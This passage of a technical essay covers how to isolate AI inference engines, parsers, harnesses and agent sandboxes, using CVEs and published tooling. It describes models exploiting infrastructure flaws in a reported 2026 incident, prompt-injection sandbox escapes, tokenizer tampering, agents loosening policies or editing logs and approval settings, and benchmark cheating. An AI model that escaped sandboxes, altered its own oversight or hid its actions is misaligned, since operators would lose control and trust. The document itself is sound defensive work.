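Models that generate images and sound may add some risk, though probably less than one might expect. Current models seem to choose from a limited set of media tokens, which a decoder turns into pixels or sound. They don't write the bytes of a file directly, so they have less opportunity to produce the malformed files that attackers use against media players. However, the decoder is additional code that handles model output, and little is public about how commercial models generate images and sound.

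In the nearest known incident, models attacked other software, not the engine running them. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a package-registry proxy during a cybersecurity test in 2026. They then took control of another company's public code sandbox and ran commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had turned off its usual classifiers and monitoring for the test. The incident shows that models can find and use a new flaw in the infrastructure around them, which makes the second and third steps more plausible. But these models were already working on a hacking test, and a search found no case of a model attacking its own engine without being told to.

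### Could developers simply make parsers safe?

Programmers have long experience of keeping data from being run as code. Web developers, for example, have standard defences against SQL injection, in which a user's text becomes part of a database command. An output parser could be a pure function, which takes in text, returns data and does nothing else. Proving that each parser is pure would rule out flaws like CVE-2025-9141, and software could do much of the checking.

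Python has no built-in way to guarantee that a function is pure, so developers would have to rewrite the parsers in a language that does or carefully inspect the existing code. Purity would not prevent every fault, since a pure function can still spend hours on a bad regular expression. Parsers remain a regular source of vulnerabilities even though the remedies are well known. For example, the Qwen3 Coder parser needed only a safer conversion function, which Python already had. An operator who cannot be sure of the parser can at least run it in a separate process with few privileges.

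A different objection is that models will not need to break in. A company that uses models to run its experiments, manage its security and write its software has to give them broad permissions, which together could provide the same access as a parser flaw. This is a forecast about what companies will choose, and they could still keep the weights and the serving machines out of the models' reach. On a personal computer, though, people can grant this access by accident when they run a local model's shell commands under the same account as the engine.

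## Which parts of its runtime should a model be unable to change?

A coding agent can repair a failing test without write access to any of the software that runs the agent, but engineers need that access to install updates, fix parsers and adjust sandbox rules. Each part of the runtime therefore needs to belong to an account that the model's commands cannot use.

### Weights and engine code

A command that could write to the weight files could replace the model with an altered copy. The change would outlast the session and affect everyone who uses the server. Only a training or release process needs to write these files. The engine reads them, so the operator can mount them read-only. A start-up script can also compare each file's hash, a short number computed from its contents, with a signed list. The signing key has to stay off the machine, or an intruder could sign an altered file.

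Someone who can change the inference engine's code could make it run chosen text as commands or copy other users' prompts, without having to find a flaw in it. The code usually reaches a server as a container image, which bundles a program with its files. The operator can identify the image by its hash, so that nobody can silently replace it in the registry that distributes it. NVIDIA does this for the sandbox image in NemoClaw, its package for running agents such as OpenClaw in sandboxes.

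Inference engines compile some of their GPU code as they run and save the result in a cache. If a model's commands can write to the cache, they may be able to plant code that the engine later loads. Only the engine's account should be able to write to the cache, or the operator can fill it in advance and mount it read-only.

Instructions sent to a running engine can also change what it does, even if its files are read-only. vLLM has development endpoints that can put the engine to sleep or execute arbitrary methods by remote call. They exist only when the operator sets `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE` to 1, which the documentation says never to do in production. An API key does not protect the whole server, because vLLM checks the key only for paths under four prefixes and leaves many other sensitive endpoints open. A proxy that forwards only requests to the endpoints the harness uses would block access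 to the rest.

### The tokenizer and the chat template

A tokenizer converts text into token numbers and back, using a plain-text file that pairs each piece of text with a number. The weights encode what each number meant during training, so anyone who edits the file changes what the model reads without changing its weights.

NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* demonstrates an attack on the tokenizer of BERT, an older language model. NVIDIA's security team gave the word "deny" the number that belongs to "allow", so the model received "deny all unauthorized users" as "allow all unauthorized users". A similar edit can make the tokenizer print "allow" when the model correctly generates the number for "deny". In an agent with a shell, the model could choose a harmless command and the shell could receive a different one.

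The attack requires write access to the tokenizer file, which may be easy to get on a developer's machine. The tokenizer library in NVIDIA's example caches its files in the user's home directory, where a local agent's commands can often write. Only the model's developer has a reason to change the tokenizer's mapping, so an operator can treat the tokenizer and the weights as one signed set. NVIDIA recommends checking the tokenizer at run time as well as on disk, because an attacker could leave the original file intact and point the program to another cache.

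A model should also be unable to change its chat template, because an altered template could omit the operator's standing rules or present text from a web page as an instruction from the operator.

### Moving the parser away from the engine

Anyone who can change the output parser can turn ordinary text into a tool call or alter the arguments of a real one. Only the engine's developers and operators adding support for a new model need to edit it. Making its code read-only stops anyone else from changing it, but the `eval()` flaw in vLLM's Qwen3 Coder parser could be exploited without changing any code, so the operator also has to limit what the parser's process can do.

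A parser needs only the model's tokens, the tool descriptions, its own code, the tokenizer and some configuration, so it can run without the weights, a GPU or outgoing network connections.

vLLM can already run its parsers apart from the engine. In the arrangement that vLLM's *Derenderer APIs* describes, a client sends the conversation to a server without a GPU, which converts it into tokens. The client then sends those tokens to the engine and gets new tokens back. Finally, it returns the new tokens to the first server, which converts them into text and separates out the reasoning and tool calls. The client makes all three calls, so the parser's server never has to contact the engine.

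The designers of these systems mostly had other reasons for the split. vLLM's *Renderer APIs* lists three aims: running this work without GPUs, letting other systems reuse it, and reducing the engine to a service that takes in and returns tokens. PyTorch's *SMG* describes a gateway that moves the same work into a separate program for speed. Python normally runs only one thread of Python code at a time, which left expensive GPUs waiting for text conversion in large deployments. Separation need not slow a server down, since the new connection between gateway and engine made no clear difference with one request at a time and raised throughput by about 8 per cent with 256 at once.

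SMG's gateway is a risky place to run a parser because it also stores chat histories and holds authenticated connections to tools. A flaw in the parser could expose both, even though the model weights are elsewhere. SMG's parsers are written in Rust, which has no built-in equivalent of `eval()`, but running them in a separate process would still be safer.

vLLM's version has a cost when the response arrives in pieces. The server cannot save a parser's internal state between calls, so for each new piece it builds a fresh parser and replays everything generated so far. The data sent grows with the square of the response's length, and the work for some parsers grows with its cube. A harness that waits for the complete response before running any tool call avoids this cost, because it needs only one parsing call.

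The parser's server also has to use the same settings as the engine. If the settings differ, vLLM reports no error and may divide the text differently. For parsers that change how the engine decodes tokens, the documentation recommends having the generating server parse its own text, which means the parser and engine run on the same server again.

### One parser flaw in two arrangements

Suppose a parser has a flaw that makes it execute a tool call's argument as code, and a model's response triggers it. If the parser runs in vLLM's API server, the code runs under the same account and on the same machine as the GPU workers. If the parser is separated, the code runs on a machine without a GPU, under the parser's own account, with read-only files and a firewall that only lets the parser reply to its caller.

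| What the injected code could reach | Combined | Separated |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Yes, if the server's account can open them | No, they are on another machine |
| GPU and the engine's internal connections | Usually | No |
| Access keys | Any that the server's account can read | None, if the operator starts the parser without any |
| Outside network | Whatever the host's firewall allows | No |
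| Other users' conversations | All that pass through the server | All that this parser handles |
| The tool calls in this response | Yes | Yes |

vLLM supplies only part of the separated arrangement. Its own example starts both servers on one machine, and if they also share an account, the flaw can reach nearly as much as before. The operator has to add the second account, the firewall and the read-only files.

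Other users' conversations remain exposed because the parser receives the original request along with the tokens. Injected code could read the next user's request or add a command to that user's tool calls. Starting a new parser process for each user, or for each response, would prevent this but would be somewhat slower. Changing the current response matters less, because the model generated those tool calls anyway and the harness still has to check them.

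Separation also helps with the slow regular expressions in vLLM's older parsers, because a stalled parser process can be killed after a few seconds while the engine keeps serving other users.

### The harness and its settings

A model that can edit the harness can remove the approval step for its own commands. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) mentions that the company's harness applies approval policies at runtime and keeps them out of the tool descriptions the model reads. OpenAI did this to reuse earlier computation on the prompt, but it also means that the rules to protect are in the harness's code and configuration.

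The people who install and configure the harness need to be able to change its code and settings. The agent has good reason to save notes, skills and plugins, and some harnesses store these in the same directory as the settings.

NVIDIA's documentation for NemoClaw gives conflicting accounts of whether an agent can change its own configuration. *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026) states that the configuration directory is immutable and that even an agent under prompt injection cannot relax its own policy. *Understand Filesystem Controls* describes the same directory as writable by default, so that the agent can install skills and manage its settings, and warns that the agent could redirect its model requests to an attacker's server. The pages may describe different versions, so an operator should check who owns the files in the running sandbox.

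NemoClaw keeps a hash of its main settings file, but by default the agent's account owns both. An agent that changed the settings could also change the hash, so NemoClaw doesn't enforce the hash by default. If the superuser owns the hash and the file is read-only, NemoClaw won't start if the hash doesn't match the settings.

Changing permissions is not enough to lock a directory that an agent has already used, because Linux checks permissions when a program opens a file, and a program that already has the file open can keep writing to it. NVIDIA's locking tool therefore replaces each protected file with a fresh copy. It also removes unsafe links and leaves the agent a writable folder for its session records. NVIDIA recommends the lock for always-on assistants that do sensitive work and considers the writable default appropriate for development. A simpler design would keep security settings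 in a separate directory from the start and hold new plugins for review, since a plugin is also code.

### Sandbox policy

A sandbox policy lists the files, system calls and network addresses that the code inside may use. If that code could edit the list, it could give itself access to the host without having to break out of the sandbox. The operator should write the policy from outside and lock as much of it as possible before the sandbox starts.

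NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes which settings can change while a sandbox runs in OpenShell, the software beneath NemoClaw. OpenShell fixes the file and process rules when it creates a sandbox, so an operator has to destroy the sandbox and make another to change them. The operator can change the network rules and the choice of model while the sandbox runs. According to NVIDIA, neither the agent nor the user can alter the file rules in a running sandbox. The Linux kernel enforces these rules through Landlock, a feature that restricts which files a process can open.

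A fixed policy is useful only if something enforces it. On kernels older than version 5.13, NemoClaw silently skips the Landlock rules and relies on the container's coarser settings. An operator can run version 5.13 or later and check that the rules are enforced by trying to write to a forbidden path before giving the sandbox to an agent.

The changeable rules tend to loosen over time. When an agent tries to contact an unlisted address, OpenShell blocks the attempt and prompts the operator for approval. An approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox, so an agent that makes many small requests can end up with much wider access than anyone planned. Creating a new sandbox for each task resets the policy.

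### Logs

A model that can edit its logs can hide what it did. Several programs in the runtime need to add log entries, but none needs to change old ones. Each program should send its entries to another machine under an account that can add to the log but cannot change or delete entries. A compromised program could still send false entries, but the entries from before the compromise would survive.

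NemoClaw makes the system's log directory read-only inside the sandbox, so the agent's commands cannot alter it. The logs should include token IDs as well as text. NVIDIA warns that text alone may not reveal why a model behaved oddly after someone altered its tokenizer.

### Why the engine itself is hard to sandbox

Removing the parser leaves the engine with less text to interpret, but the engine still uses the GPU through a driver, a large body of code that runs partly inside the host's kernel. A container does not put a second kernel between the engine and that driver. The operator cannot block the engine's requests to the driver without stopping the engine, and a flaw in the driver's kernel code could give the engine control of the host.

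Setting up the container adds another risk. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives a container access to the GPU and the driver's libraries through hooks, small programs that run with elevated rights as the container starts. In July 2025, The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025) reported a flaw in some of these hooks, CVE-2025-23266, found by the security company Wiz. An attacker could use the flaw, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, to leave the container and run code on the host. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902 · Nvidia+4 · Nvidia Container Toolkit+4* (2025) lists version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of the related GPU Operator as fixed. EGI SVG's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025) gave research computing sites a week to patch the toolkit, mitigate the flaw or remove the software.

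This flaw took effect as a container started, so code inside a running engine could have exploited it only by also getting a new container started. A model that prepares container images for its operators would have been better placed to exploit it. An earlier flaw also depended on a malicious image. According to Positive Technologies' *Nvidia · Nvidia Container Toolkit · CVE-2025-23359*, the toolkit checked a resource a moment before using it, so an attacker could change the resource in between and reach the host's files. That flaw bypassed a previous patch, so installing one fix may not be enough.

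GPUs can also make other protections harder to use. User namespaces map the superuser inside a container to an account without privileges on the host, so code that escapes the container can do less damage. OpenShell's documentation says that nobody has verified this feature with NVIDIA's software for assigning GPUs, and recommends testing GPU workloads separately before turning it on.

It is safer to assume that code that takes over the engine may also take over the machine it runs on. That machine should therefore not run any agent's shell commands or hold credentials for other systems, and it should sit behind a firewall that it cannot reconfigure.

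### When a model writes its own engine

Some developers now deliberately give models write access to inference code. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had autonomously rewritten the company's production GPU kernels, which do the model's arithmetic and are not operating system kernels. Together with its other kernel work, this cut the cost of serving models by 20 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on its draft model, a smaller model that proposes tokens for the main one to check, and intervened by itself when the draft model's training ran into trouble. *EngineAgent* (2026) describes agents that add support for new models to inference engines on phones. The process includes a stage that builds the code, another that audits it, and tests on the device.

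A poor draft model mainly slows generation, because the main model checks its proposals. A memory error in a rewritten GPU kernel is far more serious, because the kernel runs inside the engine on every request.

Many speed improvements don't require write access to the inference engine's code. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents had two hours, a GPU and superuser rights in a container to build the fastest server they could. The best agent reached 8.1 times the speed of a simple baseline, while an automated search over vLLM's documented settings reached 11.5 times with the same time limit. The agents used vLLM in 169 of 180 runs and mostly adjusted its settings. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and a newer model might gain more from writing code, as OpenAI's results suggest. But an operator who only wants a better configuration can let the model propose values within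 a fixed range and have another program apply them.

If a model does write engine code, speed tests alone are a bad reason to accept it. *InferenceBench* also required at least 95 per cent of the original accuracy on a set of questions, and used a judging agent to look for cheating, such as substituting a smaller model or returning prepared text. Of the 180 runs, 117 passed both checks. The judge flagged 11, and people who audited 50 runs found one violation it had missed. The final tests used different questions from those available during development, which any operator can also do.

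Such tests are unlikely to find a deliberate flaw that only one rare input triggers. OpenAI has invested in tools, including FpSan, that check whether a kernel computes the right results, but a kernel can compute correctly and still write outside its memory on an unusual input. Reviewers should look for memory errors, new network or file access, and code that the stated improvement does not need. A second model can help, preferably one from another developer, since a copy of the model that wrote the code may miss the same flaws or have the same aims. The reviewing model should run on the previous version of the engine, so that the new code cannot affect its own review.

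The operator then has to make sure that the reviewed code is the code that runs. In a reproducible build, the same source always produces an identical file, so the operator can build the engine on two separate machines and compare the hashes. A difference suggests that someone tampered with one of the machines, but a match doesn't rule out flaws in the source. The operator also needs to compile in advance any kernels that the engine would otherwise compile as it runs, and include them in the comparison.

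A staged release sends a small share of requests to the new engine first and keeps the old one ready. The operator can run the same prompts through both and investigate any differences too large to be normal rounding. This catches common faults before they affect everyone, but a fault that an attacker has tied to a rare trigger might not appear for months.

OpenAI describes how it checks the kernels but not who can approve their release. The model's account should be able to propose a change and run tests on a separate GPU machine. It should not hold the signing key, control the build machines or change the tests that determine whether a change is accepted. A person who did not direct the work should approve the release, and the production servers should reject any engine without a valid signature.

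## Is it enough to restrict the programming language?

A harness can run model-written code inside its own process after removing the functions that open files or start programs. This adds very little overhead because it needs no container or second machine. In ordinary Python, the restriction stops careless mistakes but not deliberate attempts to get around it. Languages designed without such functions are harder to get around, but programs written in them can do less.

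### Filtering a Python namespace

When a Python program calls `open()`, the interpreter looks for "open" among the program's own names and then in a dictionary of built-in functions. A harness can supply a dictionary without `open`, so the call fails.

*EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework for agents that use small models. The framework's Python tool removes seven built-ins, including `open`, `eval` and the function behind `import`, and lets the model's code import only twelve standard modules, such as `math` and `json`. The code could count the failures in a test report that the harness had already loaded, but it could not call `open` to read the report from disk.

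The filter removes the names of the dangerous functions, but the functions themselves stay in memory because the harness and Python's own libraries use them. Python makes it easy for a program to inspect itself. An object leads to its class, a class leads to related classes, and a function leads to the module that defined it. Code that follows enough of these links may reach a function that the filter was supposed to remove. The filter has to block the links too, but ordinary programs depend on many of them.

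### The history of pysandbox

Python programmers have tried to make untrusted code safe by restricting the language. Stinner (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, recalls that a developer named Tav wrote a sandbox, safelite.py, and challenged Python's core developers to break it, which they quickly did. Stinner thought the idea was worth saving and released pysandbox in June 2010. It ran untrusted code in a new, empty namespace. Stinner (2011), in *Python jails*, says it used a list of permitted built-ins and a list of forbidden object attributes.

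Three months after the release, someone found that untrusted code could modify the dictionary of built-ins. Stinner closed the hole by forbidding common operations, such as deleting an entry from a dictionary, then had to close a second route to the built-ins dictionary. More holes appeared seven months later. In a 2013 security contest, people found two holes in less than a day. One leaked lines of files through error messages, and the other let code reach the trusted part of the program through an exception's debugging information.

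Stinner gave up on pysandbox that November. One bug anywhere in Python's core, which had more than 126,000 lines of C, could defeat the whole sandbox, and the protections had made pysandbox impractical for anything more complex than simple arithmetic. He concluded that the entire Python process has to run inside an external sandbox.

### A 2025 flaw in smolagents

Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* describes a stricter method used in smolagents, the company's library for agents that write their actions in Python. The library's interpreter works through a program's syntax tree one operation at a time and raises an error at any operation its developers have not defined. It also blocks imports that the user has not authorised and caps the number of operations.

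The values inside this interpreter are still ordinary Python objects, with links to their classes and modules. JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) reports that the interpreter did not fully check access to the specially named attributes that hold these links. An attacker could use prompt injection to make an agent write code that escaped the sandbox. The flaw, CVE-2025-9959, has a severity of 7.6 out of 10 and affects smolagents versions before 1.21.0.

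GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) describes an earlier escape, in version 1.14.0, that used modules and functions the interpreter permitted. OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) rates that flaw 7.6, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) rates it 9.9. The lower score is based on the assumptions that a user has to take part and that the damage stays within the component containing the flaw. The second assumption is hard to accept for a sandbox escape, which matters because it can do damage outside the sandbox.

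Hugging Face's advice is inconsistent. *Secure code execution* warns that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure and recommends a remote one, but in version 1.25.0, *Python code executors* describes the same interpreter as "suitable for running untrusted code". The warning fits the record better. Hugging Face also reports using the interpreter for many purposes without seeing any damage. This is plausible because a model is unlikely to work its way through Python's internals by mistake.

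### What EffGen's filter does not stop

Srivastava and colleagues list three remaining attacks on EffGen's filtered interpreter: manipulating the built-ins, looping forever and exhausting memory. They counter these by removing the reference to the built-ins, setting a timeout and capping memory. Each measure needs care:

- Python's `exec()` restores the full set of built-ins if the namespace has no entry for them, so a harness has to supply a reduced entry and not just delete the original.
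- Stinner dropped pysandbox's timeout because it could not interrupt long computations in functions written in C.
- A memory cap on the process also applies to the harness if both run in the same process.

Srivastava and colleagues recommend running the interpreter in a Docker container in production. They say this prevents any breakout from the interpreter, though strictly it only limits what the code can reach after breaking out.

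EffGen's calculator is much safer than its Python tool because its language is tiny. It parses an expression, accepts only listed kinds of syntax and rejects any access to an object's attributes, so a model cannot write the steps that introspection requires. Srivastava and colleagues prove that if the available functions have no side effects, an accepted expression cannot touch files, run commands, import modules or change global state. The proof doesn't cover memory use, and because the calculator allows powers, a short expression can produce an enormous number.

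### Languages without ambient authority

Code has ambient authority when it can use a resource only because of the process or account it runs in. Any ordinary Python program can try to open any file whose path it knows. In an object-capability language, a program can use a resource only if it has been given a reference to that resource. This reference, called a capability, identifies the resource and grants the right to use it. SPELL's namespaces apply a similar idea to groups of functions.

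Pydantic's *Monty* describes an interpreter for a subset of Python that starts with no access to files, environment variables or the network. In Pydantic's example, the model's code calculates how long a chocolate bar could power a light bulb. The code calls `nutrition`, a harness-supplied function that runs outside the sandbox and returns only the number of calories.

Monty runs programs on its own virtual machine instead of the standard Python interpreter, so code can't use introspection to find a hidden `open` function, as it can in a filtered namespace. Monty can also save its entire state when the code calls a host function, so a harness could wait hours for a person's approval without keeping a process running.

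A bug in Monty could still give code access to the surrounding process. The documentation for its Rust package, *monty* on docs.rs, describes the project as experimental and "not ready for prime time". Pydantic's commercial version adds operating-system isolation. Willison (2026) instead added a second layer by running the interpreter inside a WebAssembly sandbox, as described in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*.

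The functions a harness provides also need limits. As *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out, isolation does not prevent attacks that stay within the sandbox's permitted capabilities. If a harness provides a function that can send any text to any address, injected code can leak data even if the interpreter has no flaws. A function that reads files only from the project folder is safer.

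### WebAssembly and WASI

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that browser makers introduced in 2017. A compiler translates a program in a language such as Rust or C into a WebAssembly module, and an engine such as Wasmtime runs the module inside a host program.

A WebAssembly module keeps its data in a linear memory, a single array of bytes that the engine sets aside for it. An address in the module is a position in this array, so it cannot refer to the host program's data. If the module tries to read or write past the end of the array, the engine stops it. The module's instructions are stored separately from this memory, according to *Exploring the Use of WebAssembly in HPC* (2023).

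WebAssembly has no instruction for reading a file or opening a network connection. To do either, a module must call imported functions, and the host program supplies the code for them. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of these functions for files and other system services. Under WASI, the host opens chosen directories in advance, and the module can open files only inside them.

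A host can also require a program to request every outside action through one imported function. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) does this for model-written programs that use several web services, so the server can check each request. If a program fails halfway and runs again, the server returns the saved results of completed writes instead of repeating them.

These guarantees depend on the engine translating every memory access correctly. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), an April paper on financial agents, calls WebAssembly's isolation "bulletproof". That same month, the Bytecode Alliance published twelve security advisories for its WebAssembly engine, Wasmtime, three times as many as in all of 2025. According to *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (Bytecode Alliance, 2026), the developers found eleven of the flaws with tools based on language models, and two of the twelve were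 critical.

In *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09*, Crichton (2026) describes both critical flaws as possible sandbox escapes and lists 24.0.7, 36.0.7, 42.0.2 and 43.0.1 as the security releases. According to *Wasmtime*, an advisory from the Julia programming language's security database, at least one of the flaws affected only 64-bit ARM processors running modules with 64-bit memories, and only if the operator had turned off a default protection. Wasmtime's record is still better than pysandbox's, but operators need to install its updates promptly because attackers can search for flaws with similar tools.

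### An agent without a shell

Monperrus, a software researcher, built a prototype coding agent that can execute only WebAssembly. The agent has tools to read and edit files, but no shell and no Python interpreter. To run anything, the model has to write a Rust program, compile it into a module and ask the harness to run it under Wasmtime.

Each request to run a module has a field, `dirs`, that lists the directories the module may use. In one test, the model wrote a program to sort the lines of a file and requested a single folder. The harness logged the request, so a reader of the log knows the module cannot have changed a file outside that folder. A shell agent's log contains the text of each command but doesn't list the files the command could have changed.

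Monperrus argues that the directories in these requests, together with the files named in editing calls, cover everything an agent turn could have changed. The compiler and the tool that downloads libraries also write files, but their log entries identify those too. The log gives only an upper limit on what changed, and that limit is useful only if the directories are narrow. Because the model fills in `dirs` itself, it could request the user's whole home directory. A supervising program can reject any directory outside the project without understanding the Rust code.

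The compiler needs its own limit because it runs outside WebAssembly with the harness's permissions, and Rust source can include other files during compilation. Running the compiler under an account that can read only the project and the compiler's own files prevents the source from including anything else.

Wasmtime also gives each module a budget of instructions, which Monperrus sets to 20 billion by default. The budget stops a given program at the same point every time, whereas a time limit may stop a working program because the machine is busy. A program that updates two files can still run out of instructions between them, so Monperrus's claim that the budget leaves nothing "half-applied" is too strong.

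### Measured overheads

*Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (2026) measured how long it takes to call small WebAssembly modules and compared that with the time for a typical model call, about 800 milliseconds. The table shows those results alongside figures from EffGen and Pydantic.

| How the code runs | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered Python in the harness's process | about 0.001 ms per call | Srivastava and colleagues |
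| Python in a separate, restricted process | 28 ms per call | Srivastava and colleagues |
| WebAssembly, compiled in advance | 0.26–0.40 ms per call | *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* |
| WebAssembly, compiled at each call | about 5.5 ms per call | *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* |
| Monty, from a pool of waiting processes | 0.8 ms to start | Pydantic |
| Wasmtime | 16 ms to start | Pydantic |
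| Local Docker container | 195 ms to start | Pydantic |
| Python compiled to WebAssembly (Pyodide) | 2,700 ms to start | Pydantic |

The rows come from different machines and tasks, and Pydantic's comparison favours its own product, Monty, because only Monty had a pool ready. Even so, a separate process adds only about 3.5 per cent to the time of one model call, so speed is a poor reason to run untrusted code inside the harness. The overhead matters more when a program makes thousands of short calls.

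Long computations, however, run more slowly in WebAssembly because its code contains extra checks. In *Gobi* (2019), a program built with an early standalone compiler took 110 per cent longer to run. *Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (2025) collects published slowdowns on microcontrollers from 1.14 to 36.15 times, with the low end only for code compiled in advance. Neither result describes a current engine on a server.

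### Missing libraries and unfamiliar languages

Losing libraries is often a bigger problem than losing speed. Many Python packages include native extensions, which are compiled to machine code. A filter on Python names doesn't restrict what that machine code does, and a WebAssembly engine can't run the extensions until someone recompiles them for WebAssembly. *WebAssembly as a Common Layer for the Cloud-edge Continuum* (2022) found that WASI offered only limited support for the system calls that ordinary programs rely on. Monperrus's agent works smoothly only with small Rust libraries that have no dependencies, and its module for printing ten prime numbers was 1.75 MB.

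Users are tempted to loosen the filter so they can use the libraries it blocks. NCC Group, a security company, advises against extending smolagents' list of permitted imports because doing so can lead to serious vulnerabilities.

Models also make more mistakes in a language they know less well, or in a subset that lacks features they expect. In Monperrus's test, GLM-5.3 first downloaded a library that needed an unreleased version of the compiler. It then chose another library and had to fix a compile error in its own code. Each failed attempt can require another model call, which takes longer than starting a Docker container.

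Some designs limit this drawback with a fallback. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about medicines. Its programs may import only four standard modules and cannot reach Python's internal attributes. If a program breaks these rules or takes too long, the agent sends the original question to a fixed search function.

### Which jobs need a second boundary?

Restricting the language can be enough for arithmetic, text processing and combining the results of a few narrow functions. The language should have no ambient authority, or be as small as EffGen's calculator, and its process should hold no secrets. NCC Group suggests similar jobs for smolagents' interpreter, with separate, restricted tools for databases and the internet. But a filtered Python interpreter is suitable by itself only when the aim is to catch mistakes and no stranger's text can reach the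 model.

An agent that fixes failing tests needs a second boundary besides the restricted language. It has to run the project's own code with its usual libraries, which may include native extensions, and the error messages could contain a prompt injection. Any agent that uses a shell or installs packages also needs a second boundary, as does a model that might deliberately look for flaws in its interpreter.

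Language-level limits are still useful inside that boundary. *HexaShell* (2026), a harness for agents that program robots, restricts Python imports to give the model clear error messages, but relies on the Linux kernel to block access to files and the network. *WeightBench* (2026), a test of language models' programming, uses a guard inside Python to measure how much computing an agent does. One of Python's start-up options skips the guard, so an audit quarantines any run that uses that option. The operating system limits file access separately, so skipping the guard doesn't let the agent reach more files.

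## How do containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines contain commands?

An agent that fixes failing tests has to run the project's own code, including libraries that no language filter can inspect. The operating system can still limit this code, because a program has to send a request to a kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. Containers, user-space kernels and microVMs differ mainly in which kernel handles these requests, and so in how much code an attacker has to get past to reach the host.

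Suppose an error message contains a prompt injection, and the agent's next command tries to open `/home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519`, the developer's private key.

### A plain process

The command makes the system call `openat` with the path and a flag for reading. The processor switches to the kernel, which follows the path one directory at a time and checks whether the process's account has the required permissions on each part. If it does, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a number the process uses in later reads.

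The developer owns the key and the command runs under the developer's account, so the kernel opens the file even if it has no flaws. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls this an often overlooked attack surface, because coding agents run command-line tools with all the user's permissions. The kernel still protects itself and other people's accounts, but that protection depends on all the kernel code a process can reach through system calls, and on programs such as `sudo` that run with superuser rights on a user's behalf.

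### A container

The same call from a container goes to the same kernel, but the kernel applies extra restrictions to it.

The first is seccomp, a filter that runs at the start of every system call. It checks the call's number and numeric arguments, and can allow the call, refuse it or kill the process. A file's path is stored as text elsewhere in the process's memory, where the filter cannot read it, so seccomp cannot distinguish the private key from a test file. It is useful for blocking system calls that a test never needs, such as those that load code into the kernel. An attacker then can't use those calls to exploit any flaws in the kernel code behind them.

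The kernel then looks up the path. A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of some resource, and the mount namespace determines which files exist at which paths. A container's view starts from an image that holds the compiler and libraries, and the operator adds the copy of the project. `/home/dev/.ssh` is not in this view, so the kernel reports that the file does not exist. Other namespaces hide the host's processes and network interfaces.

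If the operator had mounted the whole home directory, the lookup would succeed and access would depend on the key file's permissions. Linux divides the superuser's powers into about forty capabilities, one of which lets a process ignore file permissions. Docker, the most widely used container software, runs programs as the superuser and leaves this capability on unless the operator changes the defaults. Without it, a program in the container could open the key only if it ran under the developer's user ID.

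Landlock can add a final check. A process gives the kernel a list of directories and the actions allowed in each, and the kernel then holds that process and any program it starts to the list. They can tighten the rules later but not loosen them. Because Landlock needs no superuser rights, a harness can apply it just before starting a command. A list with only the project folder and the system's libraries would block access to the key even if the home directory were mounted. Landlock does not restrict files that are already open, so the harness must not pass any sensitive ones to the command.

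Control groups, or cgroups, cap the memory, processor time and number of processes that a container can use, so a test that reads an enormous file into memory cannot crash the whole machine. They do not control whether a file can be opened.

The host's kernel performs all these checks, and the command can attack that kernel directly. A memory error in any part of the kernel the command can reach might let it rewrite the kernel's record of the command's rights, and then none of the checks would restrict it. According to the University of Cambridge's guidebook for its developers, container escapes through kernel vulnerabilities have happened in practice. The benchmark SandboxEscapeBench measures how often models escape from containers.

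An attacker who exploits a kernel flaw can corrupt the software that enforces a policy, as well as bypass it. Red Hat (2026) describes this risk for NVIDIA's OpenShell, whose proxy and supervisor share a kernel and its page cache (the in-memory copy of recently used files) with the agent's commands. The boundary also depends on the software that sets up the container, as the 2025 flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit showed, and on which folders the operator mounts.

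### gVisor

gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts another program between the command and the host's kernel. This program, called the Sentry, is written in the language Go and implements Linux system calls itself. When the command calls `openat`, gVisor diverts the call to the Sentry, which looks up the path in its own tables. For a file in the project folder, the Sentry relies on a helper process, the gofer, which gives it access to the folders that the operator has shared. The private key is not in those folders, so the Sentry reports that it does not exist.

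A command that exploits a flaw in the Sentry could take control of it, but this would not give the command control of the host. The Sentry is an ordinary process with few rights, inside namespaces and behind a seccomp filter that allows only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. To take control of the host, the command would need a second flaw, either in the kernel code that handles those calls or in the gofer. Go's run-time checks also make the most common type of serious kernel flaw less likely in the Sentry.

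The detour makes system calls slower. A long calculation runs at nearly full speed because arithmetic needs no system calls, but a test suite that opens thousands of small files is delayed each time it opens one. The Sentry also does not implement every feature of Linux, so a few programs fail.

GPU access is particularly difficult to sandbox. gVisor uses a component called nvproxy to pass requests from the sandbox to NVIDIA's driver on the host. According to Adam the Automator, a training site for system administrators, nvproxy still exposes some kernel paths and works only with selected driver versions. gVisor therefore suits an agent's shell commands better than an inference engine, which depends on that driver.

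### A microVM

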